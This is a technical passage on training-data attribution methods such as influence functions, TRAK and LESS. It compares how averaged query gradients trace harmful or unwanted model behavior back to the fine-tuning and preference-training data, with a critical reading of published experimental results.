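Compression becomes relevant again if the developer wants many mean queries, such as one per behavior and per topic. Grosse and colleagues tested compression only on individual queries, so we have to infer how well it would work on a mean query.

Token counts do not guarantee that the averaged query gradient has low rank. Before the solve, the rank of a text's gradient matrix is at most its number of tokens, so a short query has a low-rank gradient. For the mean of 44 prompts with 100-token answers, this limit is 4,400, which does not constrain the rank of a matrix with 4,096 rows. Even for a single query, the limit can fail after the solve, because dividing entry by entry can raise the rank. In the example above, a gradient with 1 in all four entries has rank 1. After the division, its rows are (0.48, 10) and (10, 0.48), and its rank is 2.

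How much the prompts have in common matters more. Suppose the solved gradient of each of 100 prompts is the sum of a shared rank-1 component and a rank-1 component of its own, and that all the components have size 1 and are unrelated to one another. Averaging keeps the shared component at size 1 and shrinks each individual component to 0.01, so a rank-32 approximation of the mean keeps 99 percent of its squared size. Without a shared component, the mean consists of 100 equally small pieces, and the approximation keeps only 32 percent, even though each query has rank 1 and would compress perfectly by itself.

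A mean over answers that show the same behavior may compress about as well as a single query, while a mean over unrelated prompts probably will not. *LoRIF* (2026) offers some indirect support for the first claim. It stores training gradients in low-rank form, relying on the finding that gradients have a low effective rank both within a layer and across examples in aggregate. However, that finding concerns projected gradients of training examples, not solved mean queries. With little compute, the developer can check how well her own model's mean query compresses by scoring a few thousand training examples with the full and the compressed mean and comparing the rankings.

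### Infra: the mean over 100 solved problems

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used an averaged query to find out which fine-tuning data improves a model's accuracy on math and programming problems. They call the method Infra. Accuracy has no useful gradient, for the same reason as the developer's count of harmful answers, so they replaced it with the mean log-likelihood of correct answers:

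f(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Each xᵢ is a problem and yᵢ a correct answer to it. They drew the n = 100 problems at random from those answered correctly. Following Grosse and colleagues, they applied EK-FAC to the perceptron layers and fitted it on the full fine-tuning set, with texts cut at 4,096 tokens. This computes influence on the mean log-likelihood, which may or may not be a good stand-in for accuracy.

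A ranking of the training data from 100 problems is useful only if another 100 problems would produce a similar ranking. In an appendix, Kou and colleagues varied the number of problems and compared the resulting rankings with the one from 100.

| Problems in the query | Correlation with n = 100, math | Correlation with n = 100, code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

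Kou and colleagues take these numbers as a sign of stable estimates. The estimates look less stable for picking out individual training examples, because going from 50 to 100 problems still changed the ranking a lot. The table also does not compare one set of 100 problems with another.

A rough model gives an idea of what that comparison would find. Suppose a training example's score on one problem is the sum of a part common to all problems and a part specific to the problem, and the specific part has r times the variance. Averaging over n problems reduces the specific variance to r/n. If the smaller sets were separate draws, their correlation with the set of 100 would be

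1 / √((1 + r/n)(1 + r/100))

The math figure for n = 50 gives r ≈ 29, which predicts 0.60 for n = 25, matching the table, and 0.45 for n = 10, where the measured value is 0.52. With this r, rankings from two separate sets of 100 math problems would have a correlation of about 0.78, and the ranking from a single problem would have a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking from an unlimited number. If Kou and colleagues drew the smaller sets from the same 100 problems, the correlation between separate sets would be below 0.78, because shared problems inflate the correlations in the table. The code figures don't fit as well.

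This level of agreement is good enough for comparing large groups of training examples, which is mostly how Kou and colleagues used their scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of problems with long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the scores by subject and difficulty. Hard problems in both math and code had the highest influence on math performance. For code performance, easy programming tasks were the most influential code data, and hard math problems helped more than easy ones.

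They then built a new dataset of the same size, replacing easy math problems with harder ones from a larger collection and hard programming tasks with easier ones, and retrained on it. As a control, they also made the opposite swap.

| Model and training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder math and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
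| 7B, opposite swap | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder math and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B, opposite swap | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The most striking result is that accuracy doubled on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American high school competition, but this means only that the number solved rose from three to six. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, and the difference is ten. On LiveCodeBench, which has 400 programming problems, the gain of 1.5 points is about six problems, less than half a standard error.

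The recommended swap did at least as well as the original data in every column, which is some evidence that the advice is sound, but most of the gains on the 14-billion-parameter model are tiny. The opposite swap did worse than the original data on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, as predicted. But it did better than the original data on both AIME sets for the smaller model, and it tied with the recommended swap on AIME25 for the larger model. The test also provides little evidence about the ranking of individual examples, because the new data came from outside the set that Kou and colleagues had scored.

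A second test examines the scores more directly. Many of the worked solutions go on to try another approach after reaching the correct answer, which some earlier researchers had seen as wasteful overthinking. Kou and colleagues deleted such sentences from a training example and recomputed its influence score, which requires only a new training gradient because the solved mean query stays the same. The score fell for both math and code. When they removed all such passages from the dataset and retrained, accuracy dropped from 77.2 to 73.8 percent on MATH500, a loss of 17 problems out of 500, and from 33.8 to 32.0 percent on LiveCodeBench. The influence scores had correctly predicted the direction of the change.

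### Surface similarity and concept directions

In Kowal and colleagues' comparison, querying with the loss on test examples retrieved generic concepts, and they attribute this to the usual practice of using a single example as the query. The top-ranked training examples often share words or incidental topics with that example. A developer who investigates harmful advice by querying with one answer about revenge may get back texts about identity checks and privacy laws because the answer happened to mention them.

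Their alternative uses a direction inside the model. Earlier researchers had found directions in a language model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes for a text, that track traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Let v be such a direction at layer ℓ and a_ℓ(x, θ) the activation for a text x. Concept Influence takes

f(θ) = vᵀa_ℓ(x, θ)

as the measurement function. Its gradient is Jᵀv, where J holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters. The solve and the inner products are the same as before. The text x still enters through J, so the query gradient still differs from one text to the next, and the developer can average it over many texts by the same argument as for log-probabilities. In exchange, f is no longer the model's behavior, and a training example could raise the activation along v without making harmful answers more frequent.

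To compare the two kinds of query, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets of wrong or harmful answers: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model judge how strongly the retrained model showed a trait. In every domain and for both traits, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a model that was more "evil" than the one trained on the full mixture.

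The advantage was smaller on ordinary data. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, which raised the judged "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. They then kept only the examples each method rated safest. Concept Influence did marginally worse than ordinary influence functions when they kept a very small share of the data, though the difference was within the error bars, and did better when they kept more than 10 percent. The best model came from a simpler method that uses no gradients, only the dot product of v with each training example's activations. Trained on 5 percent of the data, this model matched the instruction-following score of the model trained on the full dataset, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

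These comparisons don't show whether averaging fixes the surface-similarity problem. In the retraining experiments, Kowal and colleagues sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, ranked them by how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients over the top few for both Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions. Results were similar with the top answer and the top five. Concept Influence therefore beat ordinary influence functions averaged over a few answers, while the example with revenge and privacy laws comes from a single query.

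In principle, averaging weakens the effect of surface similarity but does not remove it. A word that appears in one of 44 answers has 1/44 of its original effect on the mean query, while a feature of all 44 answers keeps its full effect. But a training example that matches a single answer very strongly can still get the highest score, as example a did by matching one prompt out of three in the two-parameter model. Such uneven scores are realistic, since Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of sequences carried between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. And if all the prompts are about careers, averaging does not separate harmful advice from career vocabulary.

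Model size also matters. For the query about shutting down an AI assistant, the top 20 sequences for Grosse and colleagues' 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the query and dealt with survival and loneliness. These results used a single query, so the objection that influence functions pick out surface similarity is weaker for large models even without averaging.

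The best evidence on averaged queries comes from the grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues, who also used EK-FAC. They measured word overlap between the selected training sentences and the query pairs with BM25, a standard score for it. The selected sentences scored only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Compared with sentences chosen for word overlap, they scored about half as high, but removing them hurt the model's grammar more. They also matched the grammatical structure of the phenomenon more often than random sentences did, by a median factor of 4.7 across the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible.

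Averaging may not be the only reason for this. Dai and colleagues first set aside the sentences that contain the phenomenon itself, which tend to share more words with the queries. They also built each query from the difference between two nearly identical sentences, so the words that both sentences share largely cancel out. The developer can similarly pair each harmful answer with a harmless answer to the same prompt and average the differences in their log-probabilities. The prompt's topic then contributes much less to the query gradient, even when all 44 prompts share it.

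## Averaged queries in TRAK and LESS

EK-FAC keeps the whole gradient and simplifies the curvature matrix. TRAK compresses each gradient to a short vector, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. LESS also compresses the gradients but doesn't use curvature. TRAK and LESS both work with a mean query gradient, and averaging is already part of the LESS method.

### How TRAK computes a score

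Statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of removing one training example from a logistic regression. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turns a neural network into a logistic regression and applies that formula.

It begins by linearizing the model. For a text to which the model gives probability p, the measured output is the logit f = log(p/(1 − p)). In terms of f, the training loss −log p becomes log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression. Near the trained parameters,

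f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ̂) + ∇f(z, θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

so the model behaves like a logistic regression whose input for example z is the gradient ∇f(z, θ̂).

This input has as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK projects it to a feature vector φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z, θ̂) with only k entries, where P is a matrix with k columns of independent Gaussian random numbers. By a result of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, such a projection approximately preserves inner products with high probability.

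Now stack the feature vectors of all training examples as the rows of a matrix Φ. The score of training example m for a query z is

score(m) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φₘ (1 − pₘ)

The k×k matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix. The factor 1 − pₘ comes from the chain rule, because the gradient of the loss on example m is −(1 − pₘ)∇f. An example that the model predicts with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with probability 0.2 gets 0.8. The full logistic regression formula also weights each row of Φ by p(1 − p) and divides each score by a correction term. Park and colleagues left out both because they had little effect on the results. ΦᵀΦ is a sum over the training examples instead of an average, so the score estimates the drop in f when example m is removed, which is the influence score divided by N.

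The training data can't explain random differences between training runs, so Park and colleagues train several models, each on a random subset of the data. They average the weights 1 − pₘ over the models, separately average the rest of the formula, and multiply the two averages. In the developer's case, the result would describe the typical model that her training recipe produces, which may differ from the model that gave 45 harmful answers. To save computation, she can instead use several checkpoints of a single model (copies saved at different points in training).

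The last step is soft-thresholding, which moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount λ and sets scores with magnitude below λ to zero.

### One averaged feature vector per model

Projection is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the projection of a mean is the mean of the projections:

Pᵀq̄ = (1/n) Σₖ Pᵀqₖ

The developer can average the gradients of her 44 prompts and project once, or project each gradient and average the feature vectors. Both give one feature vector per model, so with five models she has 5 vectors instead of 220. Every step before the threshold is linear in the averaged vector, because the weight 1 − pₘ depends only on the training example.

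With TRAK, a researcher must average query features over prompts separately for each model. TRAK draws a new matrix P for every model, so the entries of one model's feature vectors don't correspond to the entries of another's. The models can be combined only after each one's features have been multiplied by its own inverse matrix.

Averaging does not reduce the projection error. Projecting two vectors of length 1 to k dimensions adds an error of about 1/√k to their inner product, or 0.011 for k = 8,192. Suppose the 44 query gradients have length 1 and point in similar directions, so that their mean also has a length close to 1. If a training example has an inner product of 0.5 with one query gradient and 0 with the others, its inner product with the mean is 0.5/44, or 0.011. Hundreds of the 5,900 training examples would then score higher by chance. An example with an inner product of 0.5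 with every query gradient also has an inner product of 0.5 with the mean, well above the error. Scoring the prompts separately and averaging afterwards would not help, because the same matrix P gives the same errors.

The inverse matrix also causes a problem when k is small. The values φₘᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φₘ, which measure how much each training example affects the model's output on itself, sum to k over the training set, so a smaller k shrinks them. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes this effect in a simplified statistical model with d parameters. Projection reduces a training example's effect on itself by a factor of order k/d, but the bound on the scores of unrelated examples falls only with √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, an example's effect on itself drops about a hundredfold and the bound about tenfold, so the influential examples may no longer stand out. For a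 reliable ranking, the paper recommends a k much larger than d/‖β*‖², where β* is the vector of true parameters. It's unclear how to apply this condition to a neural network, but it is a reason to repeat a TRAK ranking with a larger k and see whether it changes.

### Where the threshold belongs

Park and colleagues threshold the scores because earlier work found that each test example tends to depend on only a few training examples, which suggests that most small scores are noise. They apply the threshold last, after averaging over models, so the published algorithm returns thresholded scores. A developer who runs it on 44 prompts and averages the output is therefore thresholding before averaging over prompts. Because soft-thresholding is not linear, this can give different scores than averaging over prompts first.

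Suppose λ = 1, training example x scores 0.8 on each of the 44 prompts, and example y scores 20 on one prompt and 0 on the others.

| Training example | Plain average | Threshold of 1 on each prompt, then average | Average, then threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (0.8 on all 44 prompts) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 |
| y (20 on one prompt) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Thresholding each prompt separately removes x completely, even though x raises the average more than y does. This is a serious error in a study of a behavior rate, because the researcher most wants to find training examples that slightly raise the behavior on every prompt.

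Thresholding after averaging can turn small scores into ties at zero, but it never reverses the order of two examples. If she only needs a ranking, she can skip the step.

If the developer keeps the thresholding step, she needs a new λ. Park and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, taking the value with the highest linear datamodeling score on individual outputs. For a mean query, she would instead have to choose the λ whose scores best predict the average output over the 44 prompts. The case for thresholding is also weaker with averaging. If each prompt depends on 20 training examples of its own, the average depends on up to 880 of the 5,900, which is no longer a small fraction.

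Park and colleagues tested TRAK by training five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and comparing TRAK's predictions with the models' actual outputs on 2,000 test examples. TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels, which fit a linear predictor to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, and on average it needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Most of these experiments used small image classifiers and BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. Park and colleagues also measured accuracy for one output at a time, so their results don't show how well TRAK predicts an average over prompts.

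### DsDm: averaging scores over a target task

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, offer evidence on averages. They used TRAK-type scores to choose pretraining data for language models. For each text x from a target task, they estimate a vector θₓ with one entry per candidate training example, which gives the effect of including that example on the loss on x. The predicted loss on the whole task is then linear in the average of these vectors, so they pick the training examples with the lowest entries in

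(1/n) Σᵢ θₓᵢ

Averaging score vectors gives the same result as scoring with the mean query gradient, as long as every step before the average is linear. Engstrom and colleagues had about 217 million candidates, each a piece of 1,024 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. Scoring with the mean gradient would avoid storing a vector of that many entries for every target text.

In their first experiment, they chose data separately for four tasks: completing passages (LAMBADA), answering questions about a text (SQuAD), answering quiz questions (Jeopardy) and simple algorithms (CS-Algorithms). They split each task into texts for choosing the data and texts for testing. For each task, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens of the chosen data. On all four tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained on data chosen in other ways, and they matched a 1.3-billion-parameter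 model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two common methods that pick texts resembling the target task did not consistently beat random selection.

Many of the texts chosen for SQuAD contain questions and answers in a different format from the task. Many of those chosen for Jeopardy and CS-Algorithms look like nonsense, yet models trained on them did best. A developer inspecting her top-ranked training examples therefore can't dismiss one just because it doesn't look related to harmful advice.

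In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues chose data for LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy together and tested models trained on it on a range of other benchmarks. At sizes up to 1.8 billion parameters, these models matched models trained on random data with twice the compute. None of the other selection methods beat random selection.

Engstrom and colleagues picked individual examples by their scores and then retrained, so their result is stronger evidence for averaged queries than the Infra experiment. They measured success by the average log-probability of the correct answer and reported similar conclusions for accuracy. But they trained from scratch on general web text, where random data leaves a lot of room for improvement. The developer's dataset is small and entirely about careers, so her training examples probably differ less.

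### LESS: a comparison without an inverse Hessian

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem closer to the developer's. The goal is to find, in a large mixed collection of instructions with answers, the small part that best teaches a skill, given a handful of examples of that skill.

Their starting point is a single training step. If the model takes a step with learning rate η on training example z, the loss on a validation example z′ changes by approximately

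−η ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

A training example whose gradient points in the same direction as the validation gradient therefore lowers the validation loss. TracIn, an earlier attribution method, sums this quantity over the epochs (passes through the data). It doesn't use a Hessian, so it doesn't require solving a linear system.

Leaving out the Hessian can change the scores a lot. In the two-parameter example, the Hessian solve gave scores of 2 and 1.5, but dot products with the mean query gradient give 8 and 1.5. Xia and colleagues also note that their scores, unlike influence functions, don't support counterfactual reasoning about the training data. The scores estimate what a training step on an example does, not how the model would have turned out without that example.

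LESS makes two changes to the formula. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its squared entries, and divides the first by the square root of the second. LESS therefore replaces the training gradient with the Adam update Γ(z) but leaves the validation gradient unchanged. It also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity. The gradient of a text is an average over its tokens and tends to have a larger norm for short texts, so dot products favored short training examples and led to worse models.

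Xia and colleagues began with a warm-up run, fine-tuning the model for four epochs on a random 5 percent of the data with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. They saved a checkpoint after each epoch. At each checkpoint, they computed the Adam update for each of about 270,000 training examples, randomly projected it to 8,192 dimensions, and saved it in a gradient store reusable for other tasks.

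The queries come from a validation set divided into subtasks. For subtask j and checkpoint i, they average the projected validation gradients to get q̄ⱼᵢ, and then compute

score(m, j) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(q̄ⱼᵢ, Γₘᵢ)

where ηᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i. In the example settings in the code that Princeton NLP released, these rates fall from 1.69 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the first checkpoint has 42 percent of the total weight and the last has 6 percent. Adam's running averages don't depend on the query, so the average over validation examples is still exact up to the length of q̄ⱼᵢ.

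The final score of a training example is its highest score on any subtask, and LESS keeps the top 5 percent, about 13,500 examples. How much it averages depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Subtasks | Validation examples per subtask | Gradients before averaging | Averaged queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57 | 5 | 285 | 57 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 23 | 3 | 69 | 23 |
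| TydiQA (questions in nine languages) | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

These numbers apply to each of the four checkpoints. For TydiQA, LESS averages nothing.

If the developer treats each topic as a subtask, LESS is unsuitable for a behavior rate because it scores each training example by its maximum over the subtasks. An example that strongly raises harmful advice on one topic and lowers it on all the others would still rank near the top. To find the examples that raise the average, she can put all 44 prompts in one group, which LESS allows.

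### Normalizing before or after averaging

The formula in *LESS* averages the raw gradients in a subtask and then takes the cosine with the average. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes LESS as computing a score for each validation example and then averaging the scores within a task. Each score is a cosine, so this is equivalent to scaling every validation gradient to length 1 before averaging. The released code has a separate matching script in a folder named "unnormalized_grad", which is weak evidence that the default is to scale each gradient first.

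The order matters because a long gradient, like that of prompt 1 in the two-parameter example, dominates the average unless the developer scales each gradient first. It also affects the comparison between subtasks. If a subtask has five validation gradients of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, their mean has length 0.45, so even a training example that points exactly along the mean has an average cosine of only 0.45. The same example scores 1 in the formula from *LESS*, because the cosine divides by the length of the mean. If all five validation gradients point the same way, the best possible score is 1 in both versions. Averaging the cosines favors subtasks whose validation gradients point in similar directions, and taking the maximum over subtasks then selects more training examples for them.

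Either version needs only one vector per subtask and checkpoint. To reproduce the average of the cosines, the developer scales each validation gradient to length 1, averages the scaled gradients, and does not rescale the average. For TydiQA the two versions are identical.

### How well LESS works

Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the selected 5 percent and tested them on the three benchmarks. LESS beat a random 5 percent in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the full dataset in five of the nine.

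We can't tell from the results whether an averaged query is better than a single one. The mean gain over random selection across the three models was 2.8 points on TydiQA, 2.6 on BBH and 2.0 on MMLU. Only TydiQA had a single validation example per subtask, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways too.

The choice of checkpoints mattered. On Llama-2-7B, random selection averaged 46.0 over the three benchmarks, LESS with one checkpoint 47.8, and LESS with four 49.3. Using the original model's gradients, with no warm-up, gave 46.2, hardly better than random. Warming up on the full dataset instead of 5 percent of it raised the average to 50.5. The developer has already fine-tuned on her full dataset, so she can use checkpoints from that run if she saved them.

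Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS, like influence functions, gives each duplicate of a training example full credit, and that lower validation loss does not always mean better performance. A single gradient averaged over all tokens may also represent long answers poorly, which is a concern for open-ended advice.

### Tasks that dominate the selection

Dai, Zhang and colleagues tested whether LESS could select one training set that improves coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and instruction-following at once. They used seven benchmarks, with the same number of validation examples for each. They selected examples from UltraInteract, a dataset for training reasoning, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the selected data. The table gives the average performance over the seven benchmarks.

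| Selection method | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Highest task average (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Sum over all validation examples | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Their method, BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

LESS did worse than random selection when keeping 10 or 15 percent of the data. Its scores were on different scales for different tasks. Training examples had much higher scores for MMLU than for BBH, so the maximum over tasks was most often the MMLU score, and LESS selected most of the data for MMLU. Yet the models trained on that data did no better on MMLU than those trained on random data.

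Answer length may be part of the reason. Across six of the seven benchmarks, shorter validation answers correlated with higher scores (−0.77), and MMLU has the shortest answers. IFEval, the seventh, did not fit the pattern, and the correlation almost disappeared across individual validation examples (−0.08). Cosine similarity had evidently not removed the effect of length between tasks.

The row for the sum is the most relevant to averaged queries. Adding a training example's scores over all validation examples gives the same ranking as one mean query over all seven tasks, with each gradient scaled to length 1. On Llama-3-8B, selecting by the sum beat random selection at 5 percent and lost to it at 10 and 15 percent. On Mistral-7B it lost at all three sizes. By contrast, one selection for three tasks together doubled the value of the training compute in DsDm, but DsDm chose among general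 web pages for pretraining. Every example in UltraInteract was already written to teach reasoning, so random selection is a much stronger baseline there.

BIDS first standardizes the scores for each validation example by subtracting their mean over the training set and dividing by their standard deviation. It then picks training examples one at a time, each time taking the one whose score for some validation example most exceeds the current selection's average for that example. Standardizing alone raised the results at 10 and 15 percent by 0.6 and 0.7 points over taking the maximum of the raw scores for individual validation examples. Picking one at a time added another 0.4 points at both sizes.

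A mean query can include the standardization but not the one-at-a-time selection. When we sum over validation examples, subtracting a mean shifts every training example's score by the same amount, so only the division by the standard deviations affects the ranking. This division gives each validation example a fixed weight. The developer can estimate the weights by scoring a random sample of a few hundred training examples on each validation example, and then compute one weighted mean query.

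Xia and colleagues designed LESS for one target skill at a time, which Dai, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may explain its poor results. The differences in the average are also only about half a point. The clearest failure is on BBH, where LESS scored 2 to 3 points below random selection at every size. Still, the finding matters when comparing scores between groups of prompts, because a higher score for one group may only mean that the group has shorter answers.

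### A probe against a LESS-type baseline

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used attribution for a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an open language model, refuses many harmful requests but sometimes complies when the user adds an instruction such as a word limit. It learned this behavior during preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. In some of the dataset's 378,341 pairs, a harmful answer was marked as the better one.

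Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that trigger the behavior, each with a harmful and a harmless answer. For each prompt, they took the model's average activations at one layer on the harmful answer and subtracted those on the harmless answer, then averaged the 150 differences. This average, which they call a probing vector, plays the same role as a mean query gradient but is computed from activations. They then ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between the probing vector and the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers.

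For comparison, they adapted LESS to preference training, using the same 150 prompts as the validation set. They also had a language model rate how toxic the answers were. Then they removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched which answer was marked as better, and retrained. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on 120 test prompts with 100 answers each. With unchanged data, the rate was 7.6 percent.

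| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS-type gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probing vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Maximum over 150 separate vectors | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

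The probing vector and the LESS-type baseline each did better in three of the six comparisons, although Xiao and Aranguri conclude that their method, the probing vector, outperforms gradient-based attribution. The probing vector did achieve the lowest rate, 1.7 percent. Some of the differences are probably noise. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7 and 8.2 percent, so two training runs can differ by about 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Only two differences between the methods are clearly larger. The probing vector was better by 2.9 points when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, and the LESS-type baseline was better by 3.8 points when they switched 12,000.

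They suggest that gradients are noisier for training pairs that differ more from the queries, which would explain why removing 30,000 pairs with the LESS-type ranking worked worse than removing 12,000. But switching 30,000 pairs from the same ranking worked about as well as switching 12,000, so noise further down the ranking can't be the whole explanation.

The stronger argument for the probing vector is its speed. Ranking the whole dataset took 12 hours on one GPU, compared with 128 hours for the LESS-type gradients. The probing vector requires that the behavior correspond to a direction in the model's activations, and Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behavior.

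Xiao and Aranguri also compare an average with a maximum on the same queries, though with activations instead of gradients. Averaging the 150 vectors did better than taking the highest similarity to any of them when they removed 12,000 or 30,000 pairs, and the two methods did about equally well in the other four columns. The maximum did better in a different test. The preferred answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and Xiao and Aranguri removed all the pairs from the four models most overrepresented among the top 3,000. The rate of harmful answers was then 1.2 percent with the maximum and 2.3 percent with the average.

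### Extensions since LESS

Several newer methods keep the basic comparison in LESS and change one part of it. NICE replaces the gradient of the validation loss with an estimate based on the scores of sampled answers. QLESS (2025) shrinks the gradient store by dividing each stored gradient by its largest absolute entry and rounding to a few bits. It rounds only the training gradients, so the score of a mean query still equals the average of the individual queries' scores.

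*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) avoids the gradient store by swapping the roles of the two datasets. One gradient step on the mean validation loss moves the parameters by −ηq̄, which changes the loss on training example m by about −η q̄ᵀgₘ. The dot product q̄ᵀgₘ is the same as in LESS, before the changes for Adam and cosine similarity. The developer can take a small training step on her 44 harmful answers and measure the loss on each of the 5,900 training examples before and after. The examples whose loss falls the most have gradients with the largest dot products with the mean query gradient. This takes two forward passes per training example and no individual training gradients. The step must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but large enough for the change in loss to exceed rounding error.

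The random projection is also optional when there is only one query. Bergson's documentation includes a recipe that scores training examples against a mean query gradient using full gradients and no Hessian. This is close to LESS with one checkpoint and one subtask, but without the projection error.

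## What averaging saves and what it gives up

How much a developer saves by averaging depends on the cost of a solve relative to the cost of a gradient. Let T be the cost of one gradient, S the cost of one solve, n the number of prompts and N the number of training examples. Scoring every prompt separately costs

n(T + S) + N·T, plus n·N inner products

and scoring the average costs

n·T + S + N·T, plus N inner products

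Averaging therefore saves n − 1 solves and (n − 1)·N inner products. It saves no gradient computations, because the developer still needs all n query gradients to form the mean and all N training gradients to compute the scores. Both totals exclude fitting EK-FAC, which she does once in either case.

The table gives the totals for 500 prompts, without the inner products, for two illustrative solve costs.

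| Solver | Training examples | Separate queries | Averaged query | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, S = 1,000T | 10,000 | 510,500T | 11,500T | 44 |
| Iterative, S = 1,000T | 1,000,000 | 1,500,500T | 1,001,500T | 1.5 |
| EK-FAC, S = 2T | 10,000 | 11,500T | 10,502T | 1.1 |
| EK-FAC, S = 2T | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500T | 1,000,502T | 1.001 |

With the iterative solver, averaging saves 499,000T whether there are 10,000 training examples or a million. That is 98 percent of the total for 10,000 examples but only a third for a million, because computing the training gradients alone then takes 1,000,000T. For the developer's 44 prompts and 5,900 training examples, averaging cuts the total from 49,944T to 6,944T with the iterative solver, and from 6,032T to 5,946T with EK-FAC.

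For the compute needed per solve, 1,000T is not a pessimistic estimate, since iterative solvers may take thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues' solver needs only hundreds because it uses an EK-FAC approximation to speed up the iterations. At S = 300T, separate queries on 10,000 training examples would take 160,500T of compute, and an averaged query would take 10,800T.

Conjugate gradients can take far more compute, because every step multiplies a vector by the curvature of the full training loss, and Koh and Liang give the time for this as proportional to N. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, each product takes two backward passes over the data. If a solve takes 20 steps, S is 40N·T, and 500 separate queries take about 490 times as much compute as one averaged query, for any N.

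### With EK-FAC, the saving is mostly in inner products and memory

The table's figure of 2T for an EK-FAC solve is realistic only for texts of a few thousand tokens. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the solve's four matrix multiplications take about as many operations as computing the gradients of 11 texts of 500 tokens each. With S = 11T, running separate queries on 10,000 training examples takes 16,000T instead of 11,500T, while the averaged query still takes about 10,500T.

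Averaging also saves compute on inner products. The gradient of a 500-token text takes about 3,000 operations per parameter (a common estimate is six per parameter and token), and an inner product between two uncompressed gradients takes two. So 1,500 inner products take about as much compute as one gradient. Scoring 500 prompts separately adds about a third to the compute for each training example, while one averaged query adds less than a thousandth. Unlike the saving on solves, this saving grows with N. With S = 11T, it becomes the larger saving at about 16,500 training examples.

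Memory is usually the tighter limit. At 2 bytes per number, a gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, in line with the 16 GB that Heo and colleagues give for an 8-billion-parameter model. The solved gradients of 500 prompts take 7 TB, while their mean takes 14 GB.

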